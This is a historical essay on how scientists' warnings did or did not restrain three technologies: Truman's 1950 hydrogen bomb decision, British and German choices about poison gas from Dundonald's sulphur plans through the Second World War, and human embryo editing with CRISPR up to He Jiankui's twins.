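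The six scientists had written that it was by no means certain that the Soviets would produce a hydrogen bomb within a decade. But all five commissioners accepted that the Soviets could probably develop one in about the time the United States would need, which was at least three years. Opponents of developing the bomb now had to persuade Truman that the country would be safe even if the Soviets had one.

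The Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected that idea. In *The United States Military Position* (1949), a memorandum of 23 November, they called sole Soviet possession of the weapon "intolerable". They argued that American restraint would not stop anyone else, and that military considerations decisively outweighed any moral objections. They also treated the scientists' uncertainty as a reason to proceed, writing that the country urgently needed to find out whether the bomb would work.

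Truman referred the question to a special committee of the National Security Council, made up of Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. Acheson consulted Oppenheimer and Conant but could not understand why they expected Stalin to follow an American example. Bundy finds that neither man ever gave a solid reason for that hope. By 19 January 1950, before the committee had reported, Truman was saying that the chiefs' position "made good sense".

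The final meeting, on 31 January, lasted seven minutes. Truman reportedly asked, "Can the Russians do it?" When everyone nodded, he said there was no choice. The story comes from Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard it from Acheson, so the exact words are uncertain. But the reasoning matches the chiefs' memorandum, which Truman had already endorsed.

That day Truman instructed Lilienthal to determine whether the weapon was technically feasible, in a letter archived as *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (1950). In public, he announced only that the Commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb (*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). The instruction to Lilienthal was narrower than an order to build the weapon, so it might look like a small concession to the scientists.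 About five weeks later, in early March, Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort.

In a recommendation quoted in *NSC 68*, a National Security Council strategy review of April 1950, the special committee warned that a successful test would greatly increase the pressure to produce and stockpile the bomb. Acheson's draft had also included a paragraph deferring the decision on development, but he removed it to satisfy Johnson.

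The scientists' advice therefore reached the president but did not restrain him. The government followed their recommendation to expand the atomic arsenal but set aside their recommendation against the hydrogen bomb. Officials had been similarly selective with the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, acting only on the advice that favored weapons.

### Would waiting have been dangerous?

Strauss believed that Truman had decided just in time, and that if the United States had waited for a Soviet hydrogen bomb before starting its own, it might never have had the chance to catch up. The dates seemed to support him. The first American test, Mike, took place in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb involving fusion only nine months later.

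York showed that the two devices were very different. Mike released the energy of 10 million tons of TNT, and its design could be scaled up almost indefinitely. The Soviet device of August 1953 used a large amount of fissile material to burn a fairly small amount of fusion fuel. It was probably less powerful than King, a pure fission bomb of 500,000 tons that the Americans had also tested in November 1952. The Soviets did not test a true superbomb until November 1955.

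York then worked out what might have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice and the Soviets had gone ahead regardless. In his worst plausible case, the Soviets keep to their actual schedule, and the United States begins a crash programme only after detecting the Soviet test of 1953. In the case he thought most probable, the Soviets also take longer, because there is no Mike test to show them that a much better design exists.

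| Event | What happened | York's worst plausible case | York's most probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb partly powered by fusion | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First American superbomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet superbomb | November 1955 | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 |

Even in the worst case, the United States and the Soviet Union would have tested superbombs within months of each other. Building a large number of them would then have taken years, and the United States had the greater capacity to produce them. In the meantime, it would have had its stock of atomic bombs, along with the King bomb for any target that needed a very large explosion.

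The most probable case depends on how much the Soviets learned from Mike. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which supports York, fallout from the test may have revealed the essential principle, as debris from the 1955 Soviet test later did for the British. But Chadwick (2026), in *The spark of the Super*, writes that the Soviets made comparable progress independently. York's worst case does not depend on this question, but it requires the Americans to make a difficult invention on schedule. He reasonably argues that work on boosting and better computers would have helped them, though the timing would still have been uncertain.

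Soviet work on a hydrogen bomb was under way before Truman decided. Igor Tamm and several of his students, including Andrei Sakharov, had begun studying one in June 1948, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. Sakharov, who became one of the bomb's main designers and later a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin from building it. He thought Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

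Sakharov's testimony is strong evidence against the hope that Stalin would have followed an American example. It weakens York's argument much less, because York assumed that the Soviets would ignore American restraint and asked only whether the United States would still have been safe.

Bundy accepted York's case "technically, but not politically". He thought any president who had renounced the bomb and then watched the Soviets test one would have suffered severe political damage. York also made his case knowing the dates of the Soviet tests. Waiting would probably have done the United States little military harm, but Truman, who did not know those dates, had no way to be confident of that in January 1950.

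### When the bomb worked

For a year after Truman's order, the scientists' technical doubts looked justified. Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) reported that as of August it was "still impossible to say" whether any hydrogen bomb was feasible or made economic sense. Then, in early 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that strongly compressed the fuel, allowing a small fission explosion to ignite an arbitrarily large fusion explosion.

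The committee gave better than even odds of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, and Mike exploded three years and two days after it finished its report. The forecast holds up well, and York cites it to defend Oppenheimer against the charge that he exaggerated the difficulties to stop a weapon he disliked. But the committee based its estimate on an older design, and some of its other judgements depended on that design too. For instance, it expected small hydrogen bombs to be uneconomical, yet most thermonuclear warheads now in service are far less powerful than Mike. These smaller warheads weakened the argument that the weapon could only ever destroy whole regions.

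The majority annex had also relied on doubt more than the estimate justified. The six signers agreed that the bomb would probably work, but they reminded the Commission that it was "by no means certain that the weapon can be developed at all". This was true, but it fitted badly with their main argument, that the bomb's dangers to humanity outweighed any military advantage, because that objection became more urgent as success became more likely. The doubt would also disappear once someone succeeded, and since only a test could resolve it, raising it gave the other side a reason to hold one.

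Oppenheimer's views changed in this way. At his 1954 security clearance hearing, he testified that the 1949 programme had made so little technical sense that one could also argue against wanting the bomb. He said the 1951 design was "technically so sweet" that one could no longer argue this, and the remaining questions were about what to do with the weapon. Under cross-examination, reprinted in Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE*, he said the committee had told the Commission that its opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent". He then had to admit that he had signed a statement that the bomb should never be produced. His opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges against him, and he lost his clearance.

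The Pentagon, meanwhile, treated technical success as a reason to do more. Foster, the acting Secretary of Defense, wrote to Acheson and to Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal as chairman of the Commission, that recent developments were significant enough that the special committee should re-evaluate the programme (*Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*).

Fermi and Rabi's proposal could have made better use of the uncertainty. If no country could be sure its hydrogen bomb worked without testing it, and other countries could detect the test, a test ban would have kept both sides from acquiring a reliable one. Bundy thinks this was the great missed opportunity, though he doesn't claim that Stalin would have agreed. The commissioners had told Truman that the United States could probably detect a first Soviet test. But there is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to develop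 the idea, and the special committee's staff never studied it. The advisers had agreed to keep their report secret, and they left the lobbying to the bomb's supporters, which Rabi later regretted.

The proposal could work only before the first test. Vannevar Bush, the wartime research chief, understood this, and in early 1952 he privately urged Acheson to consider the proposal. Acheson thought the programme had too much momentum to stop, and nobody asked Truman to postpone the test.

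## Poison gas, from rejected proposals to mass use and back

Between 1812 and 1855, British governments examined several plans to use poison gas but never used it, although some of their experts told them it would work. They showed more restraint than Truman later did when he pursued the hydrogen bomb against the advice of his scientists. In the First World War, armies released more than 100,000 tons of gas. In the Second, Britain, Germany and the United States kept large stocks but did not use them against one another.

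### Lord Dundonald's sulphur ships

In July 1811 Thomas Cochrane, a British naval captain who later became Earl of Dundonald, visited the sulphur kilns of Sicily. He saw that the fumes rose with the heat, then sank and killed all the vegetation, and he heard of a rule against sleeping within three miles during the melting season. The next year he sent the Prince Regent a plan for attacking French forts. Old ships loaded with charcoal and sulphur would burn upwind of a fort, and marines would land once the garrison had fled.

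The prince consulted a secret committee that included two admirals and the rocket inventor William Congreve. According to The Spectator, which reviewed Dundonald's memoirs in 1860, the committee thought the method "irresistible and infallible" but feared for Britain's colonies if the secret got out. The Admiralty agreed to carry out part of the plan, then objected to the cost and offered a small trial at Toulon instead. Dundonald refused because the trial would teach the French how to attack Britain on a large scale. This account comes from Dundonald, who had every reason to stress his plan's merits. But it doesn't suggest that anyone in 1812 found the plan too cruel, and HistoryNet, a popular history site, also gives fear of imitation as the reason for the rejection.

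Cruelty did come up in 1846, when war with France seemed possible and three officers reviewed the plans. They were willing to keep one part, a smoke screen, for future use. They accepted that the sulphur might be as destructive as Dundonald claimed, but reported in January 1847 that Britain could not keep such a weapon to itself, because using it once would show everyone how it worked. They also thought using it would not accord with "the feelings and principles of civilized warfare". They advised against any experiment, to protect the secret.

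The officers recommended keeping the sulphur plan secret, which left a later government free to use it. Lord Auckland, who ran the Admiralty, wrote to Dundonald in 1848 that he preferred to delay his answer until the question was more pressing.

The matter became pressing in 1854, during the Crimean War, when Dundonald, by then 78, offered to capture the Russian fortress of Kronstadt. Another committee sent seven questions to Michael Faraday, the most famous experimental scientist in Britain. In his reply, *Faraday to Thomas Byam Martin 7 August 1854*, he called the proposal "correct in theory", since burning sulphur gives off fumes that can disable or kill, but said he could not judge whether it would work at the required scale.

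Faraday roughly calculated that burning 400 tons of sulphur would use up the oxygen in about 1,740 tons of air. If the product mixed with ten times its bulk of fresh air, it would make nearly 20,000 tons of a mixture that could kill a man within a short time. He pictured this as a stream 30 feet high, 300 feet wide and a mile and a quarter long, so the wind speed would determine how long a fort stayed inside it.

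He seems to have dropped a factor of ten, which made the plan look weaker than it was. At the normal density of air, 20,000 tons in a stream of that height and width would stretch for about twelve miles and take more than an hour to pass in a ten-mile-an-hour wind, not seven or eight minutes.

Faraday also had doubts that did not depend on the calculation. The water would absorb some of the gas, the tops of high buildings might stay clear of it, and eddies behind them would bring down fresh air. He had once been caught in the fumes of Vesuvius and had escaped by running with a handkerchief over his mouth. He added that defenders who expected the attack could wear respirators. This was realistic, because the chemist John Stenhouse had already designed a charcoal mask, which a colleague described to a learned society in 1854 (Fries and West, *Chemical Warfare*, 1921).

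Two days later, the committee quoted almost all of Faraday's letter in its report and advised against the plan. It told the Admiralty that experiments were inexpedient in present circumstances. Faraday was uncertain partly because the earlier committee had advised against experiments seven years before, for the sake of secrecy, which left him no results to judge by. The officer John Burgoyne sat on both committees.

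In 1847 the officers objected to Dundonald's plan on moral grounds, but they never established that it was feasible. In 1854 Faraday did not find it feasible, and his letter contains no moral objection. Dundonald suspected that "inexpedient" was a polite word for "inhumane", which is possible, but the papers point to doubt about whether the plan would work. A later British article made the refusals sound nobler, claiming that the committees had found his plans perfectly feasible but too horrible for any honourable combatant. It was written for the Candid Quarterly Review after the Germans had used gas in 1915, and was reprinted by Fries and West, two American chemical warfare officers.

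Moral scruples did not stop the next government either. On 7 August 1855 the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, wrote that if Dundonald would go out and direct the attack on Sevastopol himself, "we ought to accept his offer and try his plan". Palmerston reasoned that success would save British and French lives, and that if the plan failed, most of the ridicule would fall on Dundonald. The committees' advice had delayed the use of sulphur, but the plan became unnecessary because Sevastopol fell the next month.

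### "Poisoning the wells of the enemy"

In 1854 the chemist Lyon Playfair proposed firing shells filled with cacodyl cyanide at the Russians in the Crimea. This compound of arsenic and cyanide is highly poisonous and evaporates easily. The War Office rejected the proposal. According to Workers' Liberty's *Chemical warfare in the First World War* (2017), the military considered the shells equivalent to "poisoning the wells of the enemy". Playfair thought this ridiculous, since armies were willing to cut people to pieces with shrapnel.

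The reason given here is clearly moral, but it did not come from an assessment of the shells. The military applied an old rule against poison to a new device, and the rule would have excluded the shells however many men they killed. Playfair, the technical expert in this dispute, favoured the weapon.

Others agreed with him that gas might be merciful. In an article on Greek fire that Fries and West quote, B. W. Richardson imagined a few hundred engineers on Primrose Hill making London's Regent's Park uninhabitable. He would rather put an army to sleep than tear it apart with pikes. He also doubted that any congress of nations could agree on rules for the means of destruction.

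### The 1899 Declaration

On 29 July 1899, before any army had gas shells in service, a congress at The Hague agreed to restrict their use. *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, reproduced by the ICRC, committed its parties not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". It applied only in wars between the parties, and stopped applying as soon as a non-party joined one side.

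The American delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, cast the only vote against. He argued that people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel too, and now everyone used them. He found it illogical to be tender about gassing men when a navy could blow the bottom out of a ship at midnight and leave several hundred sailors to drown. According to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, he also argued that a future weapon might prove decisive without causing needless suffering.

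Mahan's comparison with torpedoes shows that the delegates were inconsistent, but they could have fixed this by restricting torpedoes too. His point about future weapons was harder to answer, because nobody had a gas shell to test.

Mahan was also following instructions. Secretary of State John Hay had written that the case for restraining American inventors was "by no means clear" and that he doubted such an agreement would be effective given the temptations of war (U.S. Naval Institute, 1927). Hay was right about the temptations, but American abstention did not cause the Declaration's failure. The countries that first broke with its spirit had accepted it, including Germany, which ratified it in September 1900.

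The Declaration is a good example of the Collingridge dilemma. Governments could agree on it easily because no general yet relied on gas, but for the same reason its drafters had to guess how gas would be used. They assumed it would be delivered in shells and wrote the rule on that assumption.

### Ypres, 22 April 1915

The first gases armies tried were irritants. French police had used tear gas grenades against a gang of bank robbers in 1912, and French troops apparently used them in August 1914, with no noticeable effect. Britain had begun testing tear gas in small shells before the war, according to Arming All Sides' *Poison Gas with references* (2014).

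German scientists then set out to design better weapons. Heller writes in *Chemical Warfare in World War I*, a history published by the US Army, that the military's only guideline to them was to get around the Declaration. They relied on the Declaration's phrase "sole object". A shell containing both an irritant and an explosive charge had two objects, so the Declaration did not forbid it. The historian Jones (2015), in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*, also considers the German shells technically within the wording.

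These shells complied with the Declaration but did not work. In October 1914 the Germans fired 3,000 of an early type at British troops near Neuve-Chapelle, who never noticed they were under chemical attack. At Bolimov on the Eastern Front in January 1915 they fired more than 18,000 of a newer type, but the liquid did not evaporate in the cold.

The chemist Fritz Haber, who directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physical Chemistry in Berlin, thought shells could not deliver a high enough concentration of gas. He proposed releasing chlorine from commercial cylinders and letting the wind carry it to the enemy. The German dye industry already made plenty of chlorine. The gas was lethal, acted at once, resisted dilution in a moderate wind, and did not linger on ground that German infantry would have to cross. Erich von Falkenhayn, chief of the German General Staff, approved the project.

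Cylinders also offered a second way around the Declaration, because a cylinder in a trench is not a projectile. This argument was correct about the Declaration alone, but Article 23(a) of the Hague Regulations, a separate set of rules on land warfare, banned poison and poisoned weapons in general. A note in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899*, part of a Swedish legal database, describes the Declaration as one application of that older prohibition. On this reading, the Germans broke the general ban even though they had evaded the Declaration. Lawyers had some room to disagree, however, because the general ban did not mention gas. Encyclopaedia Britannica's post-war article *Poison Gas Warfare* describes the Hague rules as limiting gas only indirectly.

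Better wording would probably not have stopped Falkenhayn. Haber had practical reasons for preferring cylinders, and later in the war both sides fired enormous numbers of gas shells, the weapon the Declaration described. The loophole did let Germany claim that its first cylinder attacks were lawful.

Some German commanders had misgivings. General Berthold von Deimling, whose corps held part of the front at Ypres, wrote after the war that the task of poisoning the enemy like rats had repelled him, but that the hope of victory had outweighed his scruples. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded the German Sixth Army, warned that the Allies would copy the weapon and could use it more often because the wind usually blew towards the German lines. The Western Front Association's *The Rationale for and the Deployment of Poisonous Gas* confirms that the prevailing wind was almost always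 wrong for the Germans.

Rupprecht's objection was a good capability assessment, but Falkenhayn went ahead despite it. The officers of 1847 had also predicted that others would copy the method, but their report was a British secret and could hardly have influenced a German decision.

By 10 March 1915 German engineers had dug in 5,730 cylinders holding 168 tons of chlorine, by Heller's count. They waited more than a month for a suitable wind, then opened the valves late in the afternoon of 22 April. Jones puts the amount released at 150 tonnes. A yellow-green cloud up to six feet high drifted into trenches held by two French divisions, which collapsed, leaving a gap more than four miles wide.

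The German command was as surprised as the Allies. It had regarded the attack as an experiment, perhaps because the earlier shells had done so little, and it had no reserves ready to push through the gap. The German infantry wore only cotton wadding over their faces and did not want to follow the gas any further that night. By the time the Germans released more gas two days later, Allied reinforcements had arrived. The defenders soon had primitive masks, the countermeasure Faraday had suggested.

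### Imitation and its cost

The British and French hesitated to use gas themselves because they feared an expansion of gas warfare, in which Germany had the technical lead. The commander of the British Expeditionary Force then reported that having no gas would damage his soldiers' morale, and the cabinet approved its use. In September 1915, five months after Ypres, British troops released 150 tons of chlorine near Loos. On the left of the attack, some of the gas blew back into the British trenches.

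Both sides then adopted more poisonous gases and better ways to deliver them. Shells let them aim the gas without relying on the wind to carry it. Mustard gas, which the Germans introduced in 1917, blistered the skin and could make an area almost unusable for long periods. According to Arming All Sides, a campaign publication, armies used 124,208 tons of gas in the war, more than 700 times the amount used at Ypres.

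The number of victims is much less certain:

| Estimate | Casualties | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| British soldiers, official figures | 180,983 | 6,062 |
| Western Front (Arming All Sides) | 500,000 | 25,000 |
| Whole war, the total most often repeated | about 1.3 million | about 90,000 |

Most of the uncertainty comes from Russia, whose army had poor masks and kept poor records. Arming All Sides lists Russian casualties as unknown. The total for the whole war includes about 56,000 Russian deaths, more than half of all the deaths, but that figure is little better than a guess.

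Advocates of gas cited its low death rate to argue, as Mahan and Richardson had, that it was humane. About 3% of the British soldiers on the official list of gas casualties died. The Trench quotes a 1935 American article that compared a death rate of 2% for gas with 24% for bullets and shrapnel. The comparison is misleading because the low death rate for gas was partly due to the masks that millions of soldiers wore, and because the figures do not count lasting injury to lungs and eyes.

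### The Geneva Protocol and the victims who could not reply

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the loopholes of 1899 by banning the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of all similar liquids, materials and devices, however they were delivered. But it did not prohibit making or storing gas. Britain, France and other countries also reserved the right to retaliate with gas if an enemy used it first, so in practice the Protocol was a promise among its parties not to be the first to use it.

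In the 1930s, Italy and Japan both used poison gas against countries that could not retaliate with it. Italy had ratified the Protocol when it invaded Ethiopia in 1935, but its aircraft dropped mustard gas bombs and sprayed the liquid on soldiers and civilians. Japan, which had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, used irritants and later mustard gas in China from 1937.

Germany had tabun, the first nerve agent, which was much worse than mustard gas. A chemist at the company IG Farben discovered it in December 1936 while looking for insecticides. Nerve agents block an enzyme that nerves and muscles need, and can kill within minutes. A factory in Silesia made roughly 12,000 tons of tabun from 1942, but Germany never used it in battle, even when Allied and Soviet armies were crossing its borders.

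Britain also prepared for gas warfare. The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, reported from once-secret files that Winston Churchill was ready to spray gas on any German force that landed in Britain, regardless of international agreements. On 6 July 1944, while German flying bombs were falling on London, Churchill asked his military advisers to study an attack that would "drench" German cities with gas. He thought it was absurd to bring morality into the question, but wrote that he would use gas only if it was a matter of life or death or would shorten the war by a year.

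The planning staff advised against it later that month. They expected that gas would not be decisive, that Germany would retaliate against British cities, and that gas warfare in France would slow the advancing Allied armies. Churchill replied that the report had not convinced him, but that he could not make headway against the parsons and the warriors at the same time. He set the proposal aside unless things got worse.

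### Three explanations

Fear of retaliation is the most obvious explanation for the restraint of 1939 to 1945, but scholars have proposed two others. Jeffrey Legro, in *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), argues that the culture of military organisations mattered more. The British and German armed forces had not built their ways of fighting around gas, so they neglected it and advised against it even when political leaders were interested. Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), stresses a moral taboo, which he traces partly to the Hague Declaration. The declaration had marked gas as illegitimate before gas weapons existed, so anyone who used gas had to justify it in a way that users of high explosive did not.

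| What happened | Fear of retaliation | Military dislike | Moral taboo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy used gas in Ethiopia | Fits: Ethiopia could not reply | Does not fit | Fits only if the taboo did not protect Ethiopians |
| Japan used gas in China but not against American troops | Fits | Does not fit | Fits only if the taboo did not protect the Chinese |
| Britain prepared to gas an invading army | Fits poorly: Germany could have replied | Fits poorly | Fits poorly |
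| Germany never used tabun | Fits, though less well near the end | Fits | Unlikely |
| Britain rejected gas in 1944 | Fits | Fits | Fits only indirectly |
| The United States never used gas against Japan | Fits poorly by 1945 | Fits | Fits |

Fear of retaliation explains the most, and it is the only explanation that readily accounts for why Japan treated Chinese and American troops differently. It explains less well why the United States did not use gas in the Pacific in 1945, when Japan could do little to retaliate against American forces. Truman authorised the atomic bomb that summer but never gas. Habit, dislike or the taboo must have had some influence there, although Japan could still have retaliated against the Chinese.

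A taboo does not explain German restraint well, because the same regime was murdering millions of people, many of them in gas chambers. Price's argument is more persuasive about the political damage a government risked by using gas. Italy at first tried to conceal its use of gas in Ethiopia, and Roosevelt's promise not to use gas first would have made a British gas attack in 1944 awkward even if the planners had favoured it. Churchill's complaint about the parsons suggests that he felt this political risk but did not share the moral objection to gas.

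Legro's explanation fits the British planners, but it doesn't easily explain the 1915 attack at Ypres, which Deimling carried out even though he disliked gas too. Dislike seems to restrain an army only when it has other ways to win, as the Allies did in 1944 and the Germans at Ypres did not.

Technical assessments probably contributed to the restraint on both sides, though the evidence is much better for Britain. Otto Ambros, an IG Farben director, later testified that he told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too, since much of the chemistry had already been published. The Allies had no tabun. If Ambros remembered the meeting correctly, a mistaken assessment helped deter Germany from using nerve agents.

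In Britain, Churchill had named his conditions for using gas in advance. When the planners found that gas would not be decisive, he gave up the idea even though he still wanted to pursue it, which is good evidence that their advice changed what he did. It is harder to tell how much of the advice came from analysis and how much from the dislike that Legro describes, because both led to the same conclusion. The planners also underestimated the retaliation they were warning about, because they did not know about tabun, which the British identified only after capturing German shells in April 1945.

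## CRISPR and the editing of human embryos

CRISPR is a tool for changing DNA at a chosen point. In the spring of 2015, two groups of scientists urged their colleagues not to make babies from embryos edited with it, and the first published experiment using CRISPR on human embryos produced far too many errors for medical use. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui knew of these warnings, but in November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited.

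A few scientists and a fertility clinic can edit an embryo, whereas building an atomic bomb or using poison gas in battle took a government. A warning about embryo editing could therefore persuade almost everyone in the field and still not prevent the first use.

### What CRISPR does to an embryo

Scientists adapted CRISPR-Cas9, the best-known version of CRISPR, from a defence that bacteria use against viruses. It combines Cas9, an enzyme that cuts DNA, with a short piece of RNA that matches about 20 letters of the genetic sequence. The RNA guides Cas9 to the matching place, where the enzyme cuts both strands of the DNA.

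The cell then repairs the cut. Usually it joins the loose ends, often losing or adding a few letters, which can disable the gene. Sometimes it instead rebuilds the damaged stretch by copying a similar piece of DNA. Scientists can supply a piece with the sequence they want, known as a template, but they cannot make the cell use it.

Cas9 may also cut at a site that merely resembles the target, which biologists call an off-target edit. An embryo is a mosaic if its cells end up with different changes as it grows. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so a good result from those cells is weak evidence about the rest, as Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains.

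The CRISPR treatments now in use, such as Casgevy for sickle cell disease, alter cells that play no part in reproduction, so patients do not pass the changes to their children. An edit to a one-cell embryo can reach every cell of the body, including the future eggs or sperm, because all of them descend from that one cell. The next generation can then inherit the edit, so biologists call this heritable or germline editing.

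Few couples need embryo editing to have a healthy child. Those who carry a disease gene can usually create several embryos by IVF, test them, and implant one without the disease. Testing doesn't help if every embryo will have the disease, for instance because both parents have two faulty copies of the same gene. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, cited in Undark, estimated that such couples account for fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. The numbers are higher elsewhere. Perhaps 200 couples in India are certain to pass on the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa are certain to pass on sickle cell disease.

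### The Asilomar precedent

Biologists had paused their own work once before. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford and several colleagues feared that dangerous bacteria might acquire resistance to antibiotics, or harmless microbes might pick up genes that cause cancer. In 1974 they published a letter asking for a voluntary moratorium, and laboratories largely complied.

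In February 1975 Berg's group held a larger meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The participants, nearly all of them life scientists, wanted to keep the most dangerous experiments on hold and allow the others under graded containment, with more secure laboratories for experiments with greater possible hazards. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, based its June 1976 rules for the scientists it funded on these proposals. The feared accidents did not happen, and the NIH began to relax the rules within three years.

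*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, disputes scientists' frequent use of Asilomar as proof that they can govern themselves. On the evening the NIH announced its rules for recombinant DNA research, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, held a hearing on such work in the city. A local board met twice a week that autumn, while the city council threatened a complete ban. Residents called for a biohazards committee and regular inspections, and in February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that went further than the federal rules. Within three years of the scientists' voluntary appeal, the NIH, as a funder, and the Cambridge government were enforcing rules.

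Embryo editing is harder to handle this way. Scientists can keep a bacterium contained in a laboratory while they find out whether it is dangerous, but they can fully test an edited embryo only by letting it develop into a child, who would carry any mistakes for life. Berg's colleagues also depended heavily on public money, whereas fertility clinics can fund themselves with patients' fees.

### Two appeals and one experiment

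By early 2015 there were rumours that someone had edited human embryos. On 12 March, Edward Lanphier, Fyodor Urnov and three co-authors urged scientists in a *Nature* article to agree not to modify embryos, even for research (Scientific American, *DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists*). They called the practice "dangerous and ethically unacceptable" because its effects on future generations were unpredictable (Smithsonian Magazine, *Gene Editing in Human Embryos Ignites Controversy*). They also feared that a public outcry would hold back treatments whose genetic changes patients could not pass on to their children. Lanphier ran a company developing such treatments, so he had a commercial reason to distinguish them from embryo editing, but that does not make his safety concerns less valid.

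The second appeal appeared in Science on 3 April. Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing, led the group that wrote it. *Emerging ethical perspectives in the clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats* notes that two members of the group, Berg and David Baltimore, had organised the Asilomar meeting. The group strongly discouraged anyone from starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo while the public and governments discussed the consequences. But it wanted laboratory research to continue, because nobody yet knew how accurate CRISPR was in human embryos.

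Doudna's group had the better argument on this point. If everyone had followed Lanphier's advice, there would have been no evidence about the risks of editing embryos, just as Faraday had no test results for Dundonald's sulphur plan.

The evidence came two weeks later in *CRISPR/Cas9-mediated gene editing in human tripronuclear zygotes* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2015), which described an experiment led by Junjiu Huang at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou. The team used embryos that clinics discard because, having been fertilised by two sperm, they cannot develop into babies. The team targeted HBB, the gene whose mutations cause beta thalassaemia. The DNA template for the repair contained six small changes that do not affect the resulting protein, so that the team could tell whether a cell had copied it. The experiment therefore tested the repair method without correcting a disease.

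Scientific American's *Chinese Scientists Genetically Modify Human Embryos* supplies the first two of these counts, and the paper the rest:

| Stage | Embryos |
|---|---|
| Injected | 86 |
| Alive after 48 hours | 71 |
| Tested at the target gene | 54 |
| Cut at the target gene | 28 |
| Repaired from the supplied template | 4 |
| Repaired from the wrong gene | 7 |

Only 4 of the 54 tested embryos, or 7%, contained the intended sequence, and the edited embryos were mosaics. In some of the cut embryos, the cells had instead copied HBD, a neighbouring gene that closely resembles HBB. In most of the others, the cells had rejoined the cut ends with errors.

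Earlier tests in cultured human cells had looked much better, with 14 of 29 DNA samples matching the template exactly and no cuts found at the seven sites where the team thought off-target edits were most likely. In the embryos, Cas9 cut two of those seven sites. When the team sequenced the protein-coding DNA of six embryos, it found two more off-target edits, both inside other genes. Liang and colleagues thought they had probably missed others, since they had read only a fraction of the genome. They concluded that medical use might be premature.

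Huang told Scientific American that the team had stopped because the success rate in normal embryos would have to be "close to 100%". Critics pointed out that the abnormal embryos might have caused some of the errors. Huang accepted this was possible, but nobody had published results from normal embryos to compare. He also said Nature and Science had rejected the paper, partly on ethical grounds. He later described it as basic research that "told people the risk of gene editing", according to *The rising young scientist stars in China*.

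Huang planned to continue his research in animals or adult human cells, but others kept working on embryos. In 2016 a second Chinese team reported trying to make embryos resistant to HIV (*Second Chinese Team Reports Gene Editing in Human Embryos*, Scientific American). Those embryos were not viable either, and the team destroyed them after three days.

### From "irresponsible" to "not yet"

In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese science academies hosted the International Summit on Human Gene Editing in Washington. Because the Chinese academy was a host, the summit's advice had official standing in China, where He Jiankui worked. The organising committee, which included Doudna, Baltimore and Berg, wrote that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with any medical use of heritable editing until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad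 societal consensus" that the particular use was appropriate. The committee found that no proposed use met these conditions, but it recommended revisiting the question regularly.

The second condition, consensus, was very hard to meet. Nobody said how to measure it, and a determined minority in any large country could prevent it indefinitely.

In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies reached a softer conclusion. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* summarises the committee's position as being that germline editing was impermissible for now, but potentially justifiable later for certain medical purposes. The committee did not approve of enhancement, meaning edits intended to improve a healthy child. It listed strict conditions, including a serious disease, no reasonable alternative, good evidence from earlier research, and long-term follow-up of the children. It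 wanted the public to take part in continuing reassessment, but no longer required broad consensus before the first trial.

Other bodies were moving in the same direction, including a working group of the American Society of Human Genetics, which required a compelling medical reason, supporting evidence, an ethical justification and a transparent public process. These conditions were more practical than those of 2015 because a regulator can complete a process, but they also made it easier for someone to believe, or claim, that he had met them.

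### The twins

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, assembled his team in mid-2016 and in March 2017 began recruiting couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. The team planned to disable CCR5, a gene whose protein HIV uses to enter cells. He Jiankui cited the American academies' report in support of the project, treating its statement that trials might one day be permissible as if it authorized his.

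He Jiankui's project still failed the report's conditions. The embryos had no disease to correct, and clinics could already prevent infection from the father by washing the sperm. Chinese investigators later found that the project's ethical approval was forged. The team existed months before the report appeared, so the report's softer wording cannot have given him the idea, though it may have made the project easier for him to justify.

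Several American scientists knew what He Jiankui was doing. Michael Deem, his former doctoral supervisor at Rice University, said he was in China when some participants gave their consent. Matthew Porteus of Stanford said he told He Jiankui early in 2018 that the plan was reckless. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email that April. Mello replied that he disapproved, but he remained an adviser. None of the three made the plan public. They had no authority over a clinic in China, and there was no international body to report it to, but that hardly explains why nobody alerted the Chinese authorities.

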